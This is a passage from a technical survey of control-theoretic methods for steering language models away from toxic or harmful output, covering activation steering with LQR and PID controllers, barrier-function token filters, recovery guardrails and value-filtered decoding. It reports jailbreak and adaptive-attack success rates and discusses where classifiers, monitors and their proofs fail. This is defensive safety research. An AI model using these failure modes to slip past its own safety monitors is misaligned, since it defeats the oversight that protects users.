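A correction at layer 5 passes through every later layer, and some of those layers will amplify it while others weaken it or turn it in a new direction. A PID controller takes no account of this. Skifstad and colleagues' method, Activation-LQR, does, using the *linear quadratic regulator*, a standard technique from 1960 that finds the cheapest sequence of corrections for a linear system. The total cost to minimize is

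sum over layers of (*d*ₖᵀ *Q d*ₖ + *u*ₖᵀ *R u*ₖ)

Here *d*ₖ is the deviation from the target activation, *Q* sets the penalty on this deviation, and *R* sets the penalty on large corrections. Raising *Q* relative to *R* strengthens the steering.

Skifstad and colleagues act only on the latest token's activation and add the correction after the layer has run, so that *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ) + *u*ₖ. To obtain a linear system, they average the activations on harmless prompts and compute each layer's Jacobian *A*ₖ at that average. They then work backward from the last layer. A matrix *S*ₖ records how much a deviation at layer *k* will eventually cost if the controller handles the remaining layers as well as it can. At the last layer the designer chooses *S*, and each earlier layer follows from the one after it:

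*K*ₖ = (*S*ₖ₊₁ + *R*)⁻¹ *S*ₖ₊₁ *A*ₖ

*S*ₖ = *Q* + *A*ₖᵀ *S*ₖ₊₁ (*A*ₖ − *K*ₖ)

The *Riccati recursion* must run backward through the layers because the value of a correction depends on what later layers do to it.

The setpoint is the target feature strength introduced earlier, *t*ₖ = *λ*|*e*ₖ|, and the user chooses one value of *λ* for all layers. With *v*ₖ as the direction of the gap, the control law is

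*u*ₖ = (*t*ₖ − *v*ₖ · *x*ₖ) *K*ₖ*v*ₖ

### One step in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, the feature direction is *v* = (1, 0), and the mean gap has length 2. With *λ* = 1.5, the target is 3. If the current activation is (1, 4), its feature strength is 1 and the error is 2.

Suppose the layer keeps an activation's first number and adds half of it to the second. Without steering, it turns (1, 4) into (1, 4.5). If the first number is 2 too low going in, the output is 2 too low in the first number and 1 too low in the second.

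Take *S* at the next layer to be the identity matrix and *R* to be 0.25 times the identity. Then *K* = *A*/1.25 = 0.8*A*. Since *A* turns *v* into (1, 0.5), *Kv* is (0.8, 0.4), and the correction is

*u* = 2 × (0.8, 0.4) = (1.6, 0.8)

The steered output is (2.6, 5.3). If the next layer has the same direction and target, the error there is 0.4. The controller has made up 80% of the shortfall in both numbers, whereas one that pushed only along *v* would have left the second number one unit short. The controller doesn't make up the full shortfall because larger corrections carry a larger penalty. If *R* were the identity, it would make up half.

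One more step of the recursion shows the effect of planning. If *Q* is also the identity, *S* becomes *I* + 0.2*A*ᵀ*A*, and the correction for the same error of 2 one layer earlier is (1.68, 0.85). This is slightly larger than before because any error left at the earlier layer is also penalized at the next one.

*K*ₖ and *v*ₖ are both fixed before the model is in use, so their product is a fixed vector, and only the error that multiplies it changes at run time. Activation-LQR therefore runs as a proportional controller, with a direction and gain chosen in advance for each layer. It has no integral term, so nothing forces the remaining error to zero.

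Skifstad and colleagues report that storing the matrices *K*ₖ takes about 2 GB for Llama 3 8B, and that generation slows from 47 to 34 tokens per second. Storing the fixed products instead would take only one vector per layer for a single feature.

### Whether the layers are linear enough

Gains computed at one average activation are useful only if each layer responds similarly across real prompts. Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians for each layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared them in pairs, scoring from 0 to 1 how well their strongest output directions agreed. For unrelated prompts, the score was about 0.8 in early and late layers and lower in the middle. For prompts on a single topic, it was around 0.5 even in the middle layers. They found similar patterns on Llama and Qwen models.

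The score omits two kinds of information needed for control. It compares the directions in which outputs move but not the input changes that move them, so two layers could get a perfect score while responding to different changes. It also ignores overall size, so if a Jacobian is twice as large on one prompt as on another, the pair can still score 1 even though the layer passes on twice as much of any error on the first prompt.

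Skifstad and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the activations can stray from the planned path. Let *P*(*k*, *i*) be the combined effect of the controlled layers from *i* up to *k*. Then

|*d*ₖ| ≤ |*P*(*k*, 1)| |*d*₁| + sum over *i* < *k* of |*P*(*k*, *i* + 1)| (|*ε*ᵢ| + ½ *L*ᵢ|*d*ᵢ|²)

The first term is what remains of the initial deviation. In the sum, *ε*ᵢ is the mismatch that arises because an average of many activations is not a path the model would follow, and *L*ᵢ measures how sharply the layer curves away from its linear approximation. If the controlled layers shrink deviations quickly enough, errors from early layers nearly vanish by the end.

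In ten runs on Gemma 2 2B, the deviation stayed within this limit. Each *L*ᵢ was the largest value seen in sampled runs, so another prompt could exceed it. When Skifstad and colleagues used Japanese or adversarial prompts, the limit became looser, but the controller still tracked its target.

The controller in the theorem also differs slightly from the one in the experiments. The theorem's controller feeds back the whole deviation, while the one in the experiments uses only the part along *v*ₖ. So in the two-dimensional example, an independent error in the second number would not change the correction used in the experiments.

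### Toxicity and truthfulness

Activation-LQR reduced the rate of toxic continuations to between 0.12% and 0.18% on the four models in the toxicity table above. It also reduced the rate on larger models, from 3.72% to 0.22% on Qwen 2.5 32B and from 5.64% to 1.12% on Llama 3.1 70B.

Skifstad and colleagues' simpler feedback controller, Setpoint-PID, uses the same feature strengths and setpoints as Activation-LQR but has no model of later layers, so comparing the two tests the value of planning. With Setpoint-PID, 0.28% of outputs were still toxic on the 32-billion-parameter model and 2.32% on the 70-billion one. The two controllers could differ much more in text quality. On Qwen 2.5 3B, perplexity, which measures how badly another model predicts the text, rose from 9 without steering to 22 with Activation-LQR and 376 with Setpoint-PID.

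The results were less one-sided in a separate test on highly toxic prompts. Skifstad and colleagues ran both controllers at several values of *λ* and measured diversity as the share of unique word pairs in the output. Setpoint-PID steers harder at the same *λ*, so it is fairer to compare toxicity and diversity together. On Llama 3 8B, Activation-LQR at its highest setting did better on both, with toxicity of 1.3% and diversity of 0.55, against 2.7% and 0.54 for Setpoint-PID at *λ* = 1. On Gemma 2 2B, Setpoint-PID at *λ* = 1 did better on both, with toxicity of 4.5% and diversity of 0.66, against 6.9% and 0.63 for Activation-LQR at *λ* = 1.5. However, diversity is a poor measure of coherence, because random words are also diverse.

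Skifstad and colleagues measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Judge models rated each answer, and the score is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones. The last two columns give accuracy on a separate test of general knowledge.

| Model | Unsteered | Setpoint-PID | Activation-LQR | Knowledge, unsteered | Knowledge, Activation-LQR |
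|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.6% | 58.3% | 67.8% | 51.9% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.2% | 63.0% | 63.6% | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 53.2% | 61.5% | 76.3% | 78.8% | 71.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 55.3% | 78.5% | 84.7% | 82.8% | 75.4% |

Planning helped on three of the four models and made almost no difference on Llama. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, its nearest competitor scored 71.6%. That method uses barrier functions, which limit how fast an activation may approach the edge of a safe region. PID-AcT scored 53.3% on the same model, no better than the unsteered model. The published table gives identical PID-AcT figures for the two smaller models, including the standard deviations. This looks like a copying error and makes those results hard to interpret.

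These gains may be overstated. Skifstad and colleagues built the steering vectors from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and tested on the open-ended version, which uses the same questions, so the vectors may contain information about the test answers. On both Qwen models, knowledge accuracy fell by more than seven points as the truthfulness score rose. A model that had become more truthful in general should not have lost so much accuracy, so the steering may have made the models avoid popular misconceptions while making their other answers less accurate.

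### Feedback computed in advance

Nguyen and colleagues call PID Steering a closed-loop design in their abstract, whereas Skifstad and colleagues consider it effectively open loop. Both descriptions have some basis. PID Steering runs a feedback loop while building its vectors. It steers the training prompts at one layer, measures the average gap at the next, and sets the next vector from the result. But this happens before anyone uses the model, and every later prompt gets the same vectors, even if it needs no correction.

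This is like recording when a thermostat switched the boiler on during an average winter day, then switching the boiler on at those same times every day.

In this report, a method is closed-loop if a different measurement during the run would have changed the next correction. PID-AcT and Mean-AcT are open-loop, while Activation-LQR and Setpoint-PID are closed-loop. Directional ablation is also closed-loop, because the amount it removes depends on how much of the feature is present. PID Steering would be closed-loop too if it supplied the direction for ablation instead of a vector to add.

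Nguyen and colleagues split each training prompt's gap into the average gap and the prompt's individual deviation from it. Their equations show that the control terms in an offline loop act only on the average, leaving the individual deviation uncorrected whatever the gains. This may not matter much for prompts that resemble the average, but unusual prompts are the main reason to want feedback.

The practical benefit of live measurement is less clear. In Skifstad and colleagues' tests on Qwen 2.5 14B, 0.60% of continuations were toxic with Setpoint-PID, compared with 3.52% with PID-AcT. On Gemma 2 9B, the rates were 0.20% and 0.96%. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, the two methods were within 0.06 percentage points. The methods also differ in their setpoints and in how strongly they steer, so live measurement may not explain the larger gaps. In Babu and colleagues' robotics tests, task success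 stayed close to the unsteered rate of 71.37% with live feedback but fell to as little as 1.8% with strong fixed steering. Weaker fixed steering might have avoided much of that drop.

Correcting activations between layers at run time predates both methods. In *PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a controller to protect text classifiers from small malicious changes in wording. They recorded activations on training examples that the model classified correctly and found, for each layer, a subspace that captured 99% of the variation. At run time, the controller reads the current activation and pushes it toward that subspace. Its setpoint is therefore a normal-looking activation that isn't tied to any particular behavior.

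Chen and colleagues also use a Riccati equation to plan across layers. To solve it with little computation, they assume that each layer only rotates activations, although real layers do more than that. Under this assumption, the part of a disturbance outside the normal subspace shrinks at every layer, while the part inside doesn't shrink. If errors and corrections are weighted equally, three layers would multiply the outside part by 0.38, 0.40 and 0.50, leaving about 8% of it.

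The method worked fairly well despite the crude assumption. Chen and colleagues tested it on OPT-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model that had to decide how two sentences were logically related. When an attack replaced important words with near-synonyms, the method raised the model's accuracy from 16.6% to 44.7%, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences from 91.2% to 88.7%. Despite the paper's title, the experiments used only the proportional and derivative terms. The approach would probably not reduce toxicity, because a toxic sentence can produce normal activations.

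### What the loop does not see

Activation-LQR plans its corrections within a single forward pass. Skifstad and colleagues leave later tokens out of the planning problem, so the cost function ends at the last layer. At each new token, the controller starts again with the same gains and no record of earlier errors. The text so far affects the activations it reads, but the controller does not strengthen its corrections from one token to the next if they keep falling short.

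The controller also never measures the finished text. Skifstad and colleagues used the toxicity classifier only for evaluation, and the same setpoint can have quite different effects on different topics. They steered stories toward football and church at the same time, with the same *λ* for both. At *λ* = 1, 61% of the stories involved football and 18% involved church. At *λ* = 2.5, the figures were 90% and 62%. A user who wanted each topic in half the stories would have to find a separate *λ* for each by trial and error, because the controller doesn't measure how often either topic appears.

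## Keeping generation inside a safe region with barrier functions

Activation-LQR and Setpoint-PID push every activation toward a target, even when the text is already harmless. A barrier controller does nothing while the model stays well inside the region its designer has defined as safe. If the next step would leave that region or approach its edge too fast, the controller makes the smallest correction that prevents it.

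### A limit on how fast safety may shrink

The *state*, *x*, is whatever the controller has to keep safe, such as the text so far or an activation. A *barrier function*, *b*(*x*), is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside, so the safe set is every state with *b*(*x*) ≥ 0. If a toxicity score must stay below 0.5, for example, *b* can be 0.5 minus the score. The barrier condition limits how much of *b* a single step may use up:

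*b*(next state) ≥ *γ* *b*(current state)

The designer chooses *γ* between 0 and 1. With *γ* = 0.5, if a text is at *b* = 0.8, *b* must be at least 0.4 after the next token, 0.2 after the second, and 0.1 after the third. The minimum keeps halving but never reaches zero, so a text that starts inside the region stays inside.

Suppose the text is at 0.8 and the model offers three tokens. The last three columns give each token's probability after filtering.

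| Token | Probability | *b* if chosen | *γ* = 0 | *γ* = 0.5 | *γ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.7 | 29% | 100% | blocked |
| B | 50% | 0.3 | 71% | blocked | blocked |
| C | 30% | −0.1 | blocked | blocked | blocked |

At *γ* = 0, the filter is an ordinary block list, which removes only tokens that would take generation outside the safe region. At *γ* = 0.5, it also removes B, which is safe but uses up too much of the margin in one step, though it would allow B if *b* had already fallen to 0.6. At *γ* = 1, *b* is not allowed to fall at all, so the filter removes every token.

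Outside the region, the order of strictness reverses, so a smaller *γ* is stricter. From *b* = −0.4, *γ* = 0 requires a return to the safe region in one step, *γ* = 0.5 requires *b* to rise to at least −0.2 in that step, and *γ* = 1 requires only that *b* not fall further.

Deleting the blocked tokens and rescaling the rest changes the model's probabilities as little as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let *P* be the original distribution, *Z* the total probability of the allowed tokens, and *P′* the rescaled distribution. Any distribution *Q* over the allowed tokens satisfies

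KL(*Q*, *P*) = KL(*Q*, *P′*) − ln *Z*

The first term on the right is zero only when *Q* is *P′*. The second term is unavoidable, and in the example it is 0.36 at *γ* = 0 and 1.61 at *γ* = 0.5.

### Filtering the next token

*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applied this rule to text generation. The state is the text so far, and an existing sentiment classifier defines the safe region. To keep the text positive, *b* is set to the classifier's positive score minus the higher of its neutral and negative scores. The filter goes through tokens from most to least probable, appending each to the current text and scoring the result, until it has found 30 allowed tokens. The loop is closed because the filter's earlier decisions affect the text it scores next.

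Llama 3 8B generated 100 continuations of a single prompt, each of up to 30 tokens. The block list rejected an average of 210 tokens per continuation, while the barrier filter rejected 138 at *γ* = 0.2 and 162 at *γ* = 0.7. Slowing the approach to the edge of the safe region seemed to reduce later interventions.

That advantage was less clear in a larger test. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) used 50 openings that the unfiltered model had continued neutrally or negatively. GPT-5-mini scored the results from 0 to 1.

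| Filter | Rejected tokens per text | Positivity | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.242 | 0.375 |
| *γ* = 0 (block list) | 368 | 0.368 | 0.358 |
| *γ* = 0.2 | 299 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| *γ* = 0.4 | 469 | 0.363 | 0.364 |
| *γ* = 0.6 | 335 | 0.350 | 0.347 |
| *γ* = 0.8 | 575 | 0.385 | 0.327 |
| *γ* = 1 | about 10,500 | 0.660 | 0.324 |

The experiment gives little reason to prefer the barrier condition to a simple block list. For *γ* between 0.2 and 0.6, the text was no more positive than with the block list, and the number of rejections varied without a pattern. At *γ* = 1, positivity rose sharply, but the only sample the paper prints ends in a string of cheerful hashtags.

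The classifier also has to score unfinished sentences, though it was trained on whole texts. A filter that looks one token ahead may reject "You are clumsy" before the model can add a compliment. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore tried a version that samples three tokens at a time and applies the condition to the result. It produced no non-positive texts. Sampling two candidates and keeping the higher-scoring one left 30% of texts non-positive, but the comparison favored the barrier version, which keeps sampling until two candidates pass. With five candidates, neither method produced any non-positive texts.

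### Correcting the activation

Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, draw the boundary among the activations instead. The state is the latest token's activation at each layer, and a linear probe trained on labeled comments marks off the toxic region. Their method, LiSeCo, leaves the activation alone if the probe's toxicity estimate is at or below a limit *p*. Otherwise it adds

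*u* = (ln(1/*p* − 1) − *w* · *x*) *w* / |*w*|²

where *w* · *x* is the probe's log-odds that the text is harmless. This is the shortest step to the boundary. Suppose *w* has length one, the limit is 10%, and the probe gives a 73% chance of toxicity, so that *w* · *x* is −1. LiSeCo adds 3.2*w*, and the estimate becomes exactly 10%.

LiSeCo does not limit how fast the model's state approaches the boundary of the safe region, so it resembles a block list more than a full barrier. Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso first posed the problem across all layers, as in Activation-LQR, but solved each layer separately because planning across layers would have required computing gradients during generation. They tested LiSeCo on Llama 3 8B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B with 300 prompts, comparing it with no control, instruction-tuned versions of the models and a fixed steering vector. They report that LiSeCo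 reduced toxicity, as judged by a separate text classifier, and maintained text quality.

BarrierSteer, from *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), replaces the straight boundary with a curved one. Small neural networks learn this boundary from activations recorded during safe and unsafe responses. The labels apply to whole responses, so every token of an unsafe response counts as unsafe, even those in a harmless opening.

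The state is the activation at layer 20, and each new token moves it by some amount *n*. BarrierSteer replaces *n* with the nearest movement *u* that satisfies

*g* · *u* + *c* *b*(*x*) ≥ 0

Here *x* is the new activation before correction, *g* is the gradient of *b* at that point, and *c* sets how fast a state outside the region must return. If *n* violates the condition, the solution is

*u* = *n* − (*g* · *n* + *c* *b*(*x*)) *g* / |*g*|²

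Suppose *b* is linear with a gradient of length one, and a token takes the activation from *b* = 1 to *b* = −2. At the default *c* of 0.01, the activation must move at least +0.02 along *g*, so the correction moves it to *b* = 1.02. If the activation was already at *b* = −2 and the token did not move it, the correction raises *b* only to −1.98. At 1% per token, halving the violation would take about 69 tokens.

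Tran and colleagues tested the method against prompts designed to make models produce harmful text. The table gives the percentage that succeeded. SaP is an earlier method that uses linear boundaries and searches for each correction by gradient descent.

| Model | Known attacks: unsteered | SaP | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: unsteered | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 53.0 |
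| Ministral 8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 24.8 |

The known attacks targeted harmful behaviors absent from the training data but used the same nine methods as the training attacks. The adaptive attack was new to the system and optimized its prompts against the defended model. It is the harder and more informative test, and over half of the attempts on Gemma still succeeded.

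On Qwen, a correction ten times weaker stopped the known attacks just as well, holding their success rate to 0.2%. This suggests that, against those attacks, blocking further movement in the wrong direction matters more than pulling states back. A stronger correction did help against the adaptive attack, which succeeded 56.8% of the time at *c* = 0.001 and 1.3% at *c* = 0.3. But at *c* = 0.3, the model also refused 70% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 28% without steering.

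At BarrierSteer's default setting, most models kept their general abilities. The exception was Qwen, whose accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Three other steering methods caused almost the same drop, and weakening BarrierSteer's correction did not help, so any intervention at the chosen layer may reduce Qwen's accuracy.

A designer can also train separate barriers for separate risks and merge them with a smooth function that is never larger than the smallest of them. If the merged value is at least zero, every barrier is satisfied. Merging 14 barriers on Qwen cut harmful responses from 22.8% to 0.9%, while single barriers averaged 4.7%. Linear probes merged the same way left 2.9% of responses harmful, so the curved boundaries helped. Tran and colleagues also tried using the learned barrier only to switch a fixed steering vector on and off. This stopped fewer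 attacks than BarrierSteer did, which is evidence that calculating the direction and size of each correction helps beyond detecting when one is needed.

### Steering through an extra token

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) proposes adding one artificial token before the prompt and steering only that token's activation as it passes through the layers. The method treats the activations of all the tokens as the state and depth as continuous time. A toxicity classifier defines the boundary of the safe region for the last token, whose activation determines the next word.

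The extra token affects the last token only through attention, so a correction can't immediately change the rate at which *b* changes, only how that rate develops afterward. The controller therefore has to keep both *b* and a combination of *b* and its rate of change non-negative. Silvestre and colleagues prove that a suitable correction exists under mild conditions on the classifier, but they do not design a controller or run an experiment.

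An ordinary barrier allows the state to settle very close to the edge, where a small error could push it over. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, keep the extra token but require *b* to stay above a margin *ε*. They use a *barrier Lyapunov function*, a penalty that becomes infinite at the margin:

*V* = ln(*b* / (*b* − *ε*))

The controller must reduce *V* toward its value at a comfortable clearance. With the paper's margin of 0.1 and clearance of 0.3, a state at *b* = 0.2 must improve by at least 0.12 per unit of time, whereas an ordinary barrier would still allow it to get worse.

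This was tested on a toy transformer with two tokens and one attention head. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the toxicity threshold was 0.340, compared with 0.080 for an ordinary barrier. No run crossed the threshold, but 1.3% broke the margin that the theorem guarantees, plausibly because the theorem assumes continuous correction while the simulation corrects in steps. The average control effort was 24.2, compared with 0.43 for the ordinary barrier. Under a moderate worst-case disturbance, 18% of runs crossed the threshold, compared with 55% for the ordinary barrier. At twice that disturbance, the figures were 65% and 78%.

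### States that are safe now and doomed later

A car 20 meters from a wall that needs 30 meters to stop has not hit anything. A barrier based on distance alone would rate it as safe, although every available action ends in a crash. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, deal with this by scoring a state by its best possible future. If *m* is the distance from failure, then

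*V*(*x*) = max over all policies of (min over all future times of *m*)

For the car, *V* is −10. From any state where *V* is at least zero, some action keeps *V* at or above zero, as a barrier function requires. This *V* assumes the safest possible behavior from now on, unlike the value function introduced earlier, which assumes that the model continues normally.

Nobody can calculate *V* exactly for a realistic task, so Pandya and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model in a simulator to estimate it for each possible action. Their guardrail, ReGuard, allows an agent's action if the estimate is positive. Otherwise, it substitutes the action with the highest estimate instead of just refusing.

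In the driving test, the model reads a written description of the road and chooses to steer left, right or straight ahead. Driving on its own, ReGuard reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed, by hitting an obstacle or leaving the road, in 18.8%. A version that could read the simulator's true state reached the goal in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. The best of five general-purpose models prompted to drive safely, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, reached the goal in 39.5%.

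In another comparison, the researchers trained a monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. They paired it with a recovery policy that reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. The pair barely improved on the unprotected agents because the monitor handed over control too late for the policy to recover. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents it protected.

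The learned boundary was still inaccurate. ReGuard recognized 99% of the actions it could recover from but only 56% of those it could not, so it often overestimated its ability to recover.

In the shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded on seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without special training, while Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on five. Eight carts are too few to rank the systems.

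In a third test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated human driver. It cut failures from 54.7% to 25.4% with an ordinary driver, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% with one who ignored advice that did not sound urgent. ReGuard was given the correct maneuver each time, so the weak point was the actuator.

Errors are usually easier to recover from in text than in driving, because a reply that starts badly can still end in a refusal. But *RBCBF*, a method that combines barriers with rollback, treats a harmful ending as the result of risk accumulated over the earlier text.

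### What the guarantees cover

Most of these methods come with a proof, but each proof concerns a score, under conditions that a deployed model may not meet.

| Method | What the proof covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CBF-LLM | The classifier's score for the text stays at zero or above | The text starts inside, and an allowed token always exists |
| LiSeCo | Each probe's toxicity estimate stays within the limit | None about later layers, because the proof stops at the corrected activation |
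| BarrierSteer | The corrected movement satisfies the learned barrier condition | Activations change smoothly and almost linearly over one step |
| Barrier Lyapunov control | The toxicity score stays a fixed margin below the threshold | Continuous corrections of unlimited size, a smooth classifier and a suitable starting state |
| ReGuard | An exact *V* would identify every avoidable failure | The trained model only estimates *V* |

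Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso describe LiSeCo's guarantee as holding "in probability", but that probability is the probe's estimate, so a limit of 10% does not mean that at most 10% of outputs will be toxic. Because LiSeCo steers along the probe's direction, the separate classifier's toxicity scores are better evidence that it works than the probe's.

The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes the extra-token result as holding for almost every choice of model weights. Singh and colleagues point out that the weights for which it fails can differ from state to state, so a designer would have to check a particular model throughout the region it will visit. They have not done this for any pretrained model, and they make no claim about deployed ones.

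Even with a valid proof, the text can become unsafe if the classifier misplaces the boundary of the safe region. If the classifier overrates safety by 0.2 in the example with *γ* = 0.5, the lowest measured value the filter allows falls from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, while the true value falls from 0.6 to 0.2, 0 and −0.1. The text can therefore leave the safe region at the third token, even though every logged value is positive and the filter has worked as designed.

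A margin helps if the size of the error is known. Singh and colleagues show, for instance, that if a smooth substitute for a classifier is always within 0.04 of the original, keeping the substitute at least 0.1 inside the boundary keeps the original at least 0.06 inside. This covers the gap between the two classifiers, but nobody has a similar bound on the gap between a classifier and actual harm, and adaptive attacks search for the places where that gap is largest.

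Small failure rates also add up over a long reply. Miyaoka and Inoue mention relaxing their condition so that each token only has to satisfy it with high probability. If that probability were 99.9% and failures were independent, a 200-token reply would stay inside the region about 82% of the time.

A score counts as a barrier function only if, in every state, some permitted action (here, a token) satisfies the barrier condition. This requirement is easy to overlook because it is part of the definition, and training a good classifier does not ensure it. At *γ* = 1, Miyaoka and Inoue's filter rejected about 350 candidates for each token it produced. The published procedure keeps searching until it has 30 allowed tokens and does not specify what to do if there are fewer.

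Methods that correct activations rarely lack a possible correction, because they can always add a longer vector, but they can saturate. Singh and colleagues note that their correction grows without limit as the extra token loses its influence on the score, and that capping the correction's size voids the guarantee. If the token has no influence and the condition fails, their algorithm reports that no certificate is available. When a token filter can't meet its condition, it can lower *γ*, end the reply, or delete some of the text and try again.

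## Filtering, rolling back and resampling text when a monitor objects

A system that deletes text and tries again needs a monitor to flag the word, sentence or answer to remove. The monitor can judge finished text or estimate the value function *V*, the chance that a partly written response will end well. A value estimate works better on unfinished sentences than the sentiment classifier in the barrier experiments did, because it accounts for what the model usually writes next.

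### Tilting and thresholding

Let *π*(*y*) be the model's probability for the next token *y*, and *V*(*y*) the value of the text once *y* is added. Many guided decoding methods *tilt* the whole distribution toward high-value tokens:

new probability of *y* ∝ *π*(*y*) · exp(*λV*(*y*))

The number *λ* sets the strength of the guidance. The alternative is to forbid every token whose value is below a threshold *c*:

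new probability of *y* = *π*(*y*) / *Z* if *V*(*y*) ≥ *c*, and 0 otherwise

*Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens. This is the barrier condition with *b* = *V* − *c* and *γ* = 0, so it also changes the model's probabilities as little as possible while meeting the threshold.

| Token | *V* | No guidance | Tilt, *λ* = 2 | Tilt, *λ* = 10 | Threshold, *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
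| A | 0.9 | 60% | 73% | 94% | 67% |
| B | 0.7 | 30% | 24.5% | 6% | 33% |
| C | 0.1 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.005% | 0% |

The weak tilt still lets C through fairly often. The strong tilt nearly eliminates C but also cuts B from 30% to 6%, although B is fairly safe. The threshold removes C and keeps A twice as likely as B.

Tilting is also more sensitive to errors in the score. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every score is off by at most *η*, the probability of any group of tokens shifts by at most tanh(*λη*/2). With *λ* = 10 and *η* = 0.1, the largest possible shift is about 0.46. It occurs when a group of tokens should have 27% of the probability, but the scores are 0.1 too high for those tokens and 0.1 too low for all others, which raises the group's share to 73%.

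The threshold rule makes mistakes only on tokens whose true value is within *η* of *c*. In the table, errors of 0.1 or less could not change the last column, but they could raise B's share under the strong tilt from 6% to 33%. A threshold of 0.75 would be more sensitive to errors, because overrating B by 0.1 would raise its probability from zero to 33%.

### Value-filtered decoding

Einbinder and colleagues apply the threshold rule to every token:

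1. The model proposes one token.
2. A small network reads the model's activation with that token added and estimates *V*.
3. If the estimate is at least *c*, the token stays.
4. If not, the sampler draws 39 more tokens and keeps the first one that passes.
5. If none passes, it keeps the one with the highest estimate.

If *V* were exact, the filter would never run out of allowed tokens on a response that starts at or above *c*. The current value is the average of the values after each possible next token, so at least one next token must have a value at least as high. A learned estimate may not satisfy this averaging property, and 40 draws may miss the allowed tokens even when they exist.

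The filter makes a *false intervention* when it rejects a token in a response that would have ended safely. To limit how often this happens, Einbinder and colleagues compare how likely the text so far would be among unsafe responses and among safe ones. If *p* is the share of responses to the prompt that are safe, the ratio is

*S* = (1 − *V*)/*V* · *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* starts at 1, and among safe responses its average stays at 1. *Ville's inequality* states that the chance of such a ratio ever reaching *k* is at most 1/*k*. For *V* to fall below *c*, *S* must exceed (1 − *c*)/*c* · *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives

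chance of a false intervention ≤ *c*/(1 − *c*) · (1 − *p*)/*p*

If 90% of the responses to every prompt are safe, *S* has to reach 81 before *V* falls to 0.1, so the limit at *c* = 0.1 is 1/81, or 1.2%. At *c* = 0.5, *S* has to reach only 9, and the limit is 11%. For a mixture of prompts, the limit averaged over safe responses depends only on their overall share, so the same figures hold if 90% is an average. Riskier prompts can have many more false interventions. For a prompt with 50% safe responses, the limit at *c* = 0.5 is 100%.

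This argument applies only to the exact *V*. A learned estimate that is consistently too low would trigger the filter constantly, and random errors also matter because one low estimate in 200 tokens is enough to trigger it. The network in these experiments separated safe from unsafe responses well, with an AUROC of at least 0.938, but its probabilities were off by 0.13 to 0.20 on average.

Einbinder and colleagues therefore calibrate the threshold on real responses. They collect responses that ended safely, record the lowest estimate in each, and choose the highest *c* that would have interrupted no more than a permitted number of them. With 860 safe responses and a 5% limit, the permitted number is 42. The limit holds for any estimator, as long as new responses resemble the calibration set, but a poor estimator results in a threshold too low to stop much. The guarantee covers only unnecessary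 interventions and does not limit harmful text.

The table shows results for one public set of prompts, on which 84% of responses were harmless without the filter.

| Limit on false interventions | Harmless | Helpful | Responses left unchanged | All 40 tokens failed at least once | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 0.5% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 1.5% | 65.4 |
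| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 4.5% | 61.7 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 9.5% | 57.4 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 68.0% | 44.7 |

At the 5% limit, the filter had no measurable effect on safety. It clearly improved safety only when it was allowed to change a quarter to a half of the responses that were already safe. But the three rival methods changed every response, so the filter still preserved far more of the original text. It balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as they did.

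Llama 3.1 8B, with the same instructions, both labeled the training data and graded the results, so the filter may have partly learned to satisfy that judge. Einbinder and colleagues checked 280 of its labels and agreed with 91.4%. They also print six examples, chosen to show failures as well as successes. In three of them, the filter turned a response that would have been safe into an unsafe one. This can happen because rejecting a token makes the model generate a different continuation, which may be less safe than the original.

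One robustness experiment added random noise to the estimates and compared the filter with a tilt. The filter's responses were harmless more often in 14 of 15 comparisons. On one set of prompts, however, noise as large as the estimate's own variation lowered the filter's rate of harmless responses from 93.5% to 85.0%, while the tilt's rate did not fall. The tilt ran at *λ* = 0.2, where the score and any errors in it have little effect, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction that a strong tilt is more fragile than a threshold.

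### What a retry can achieve

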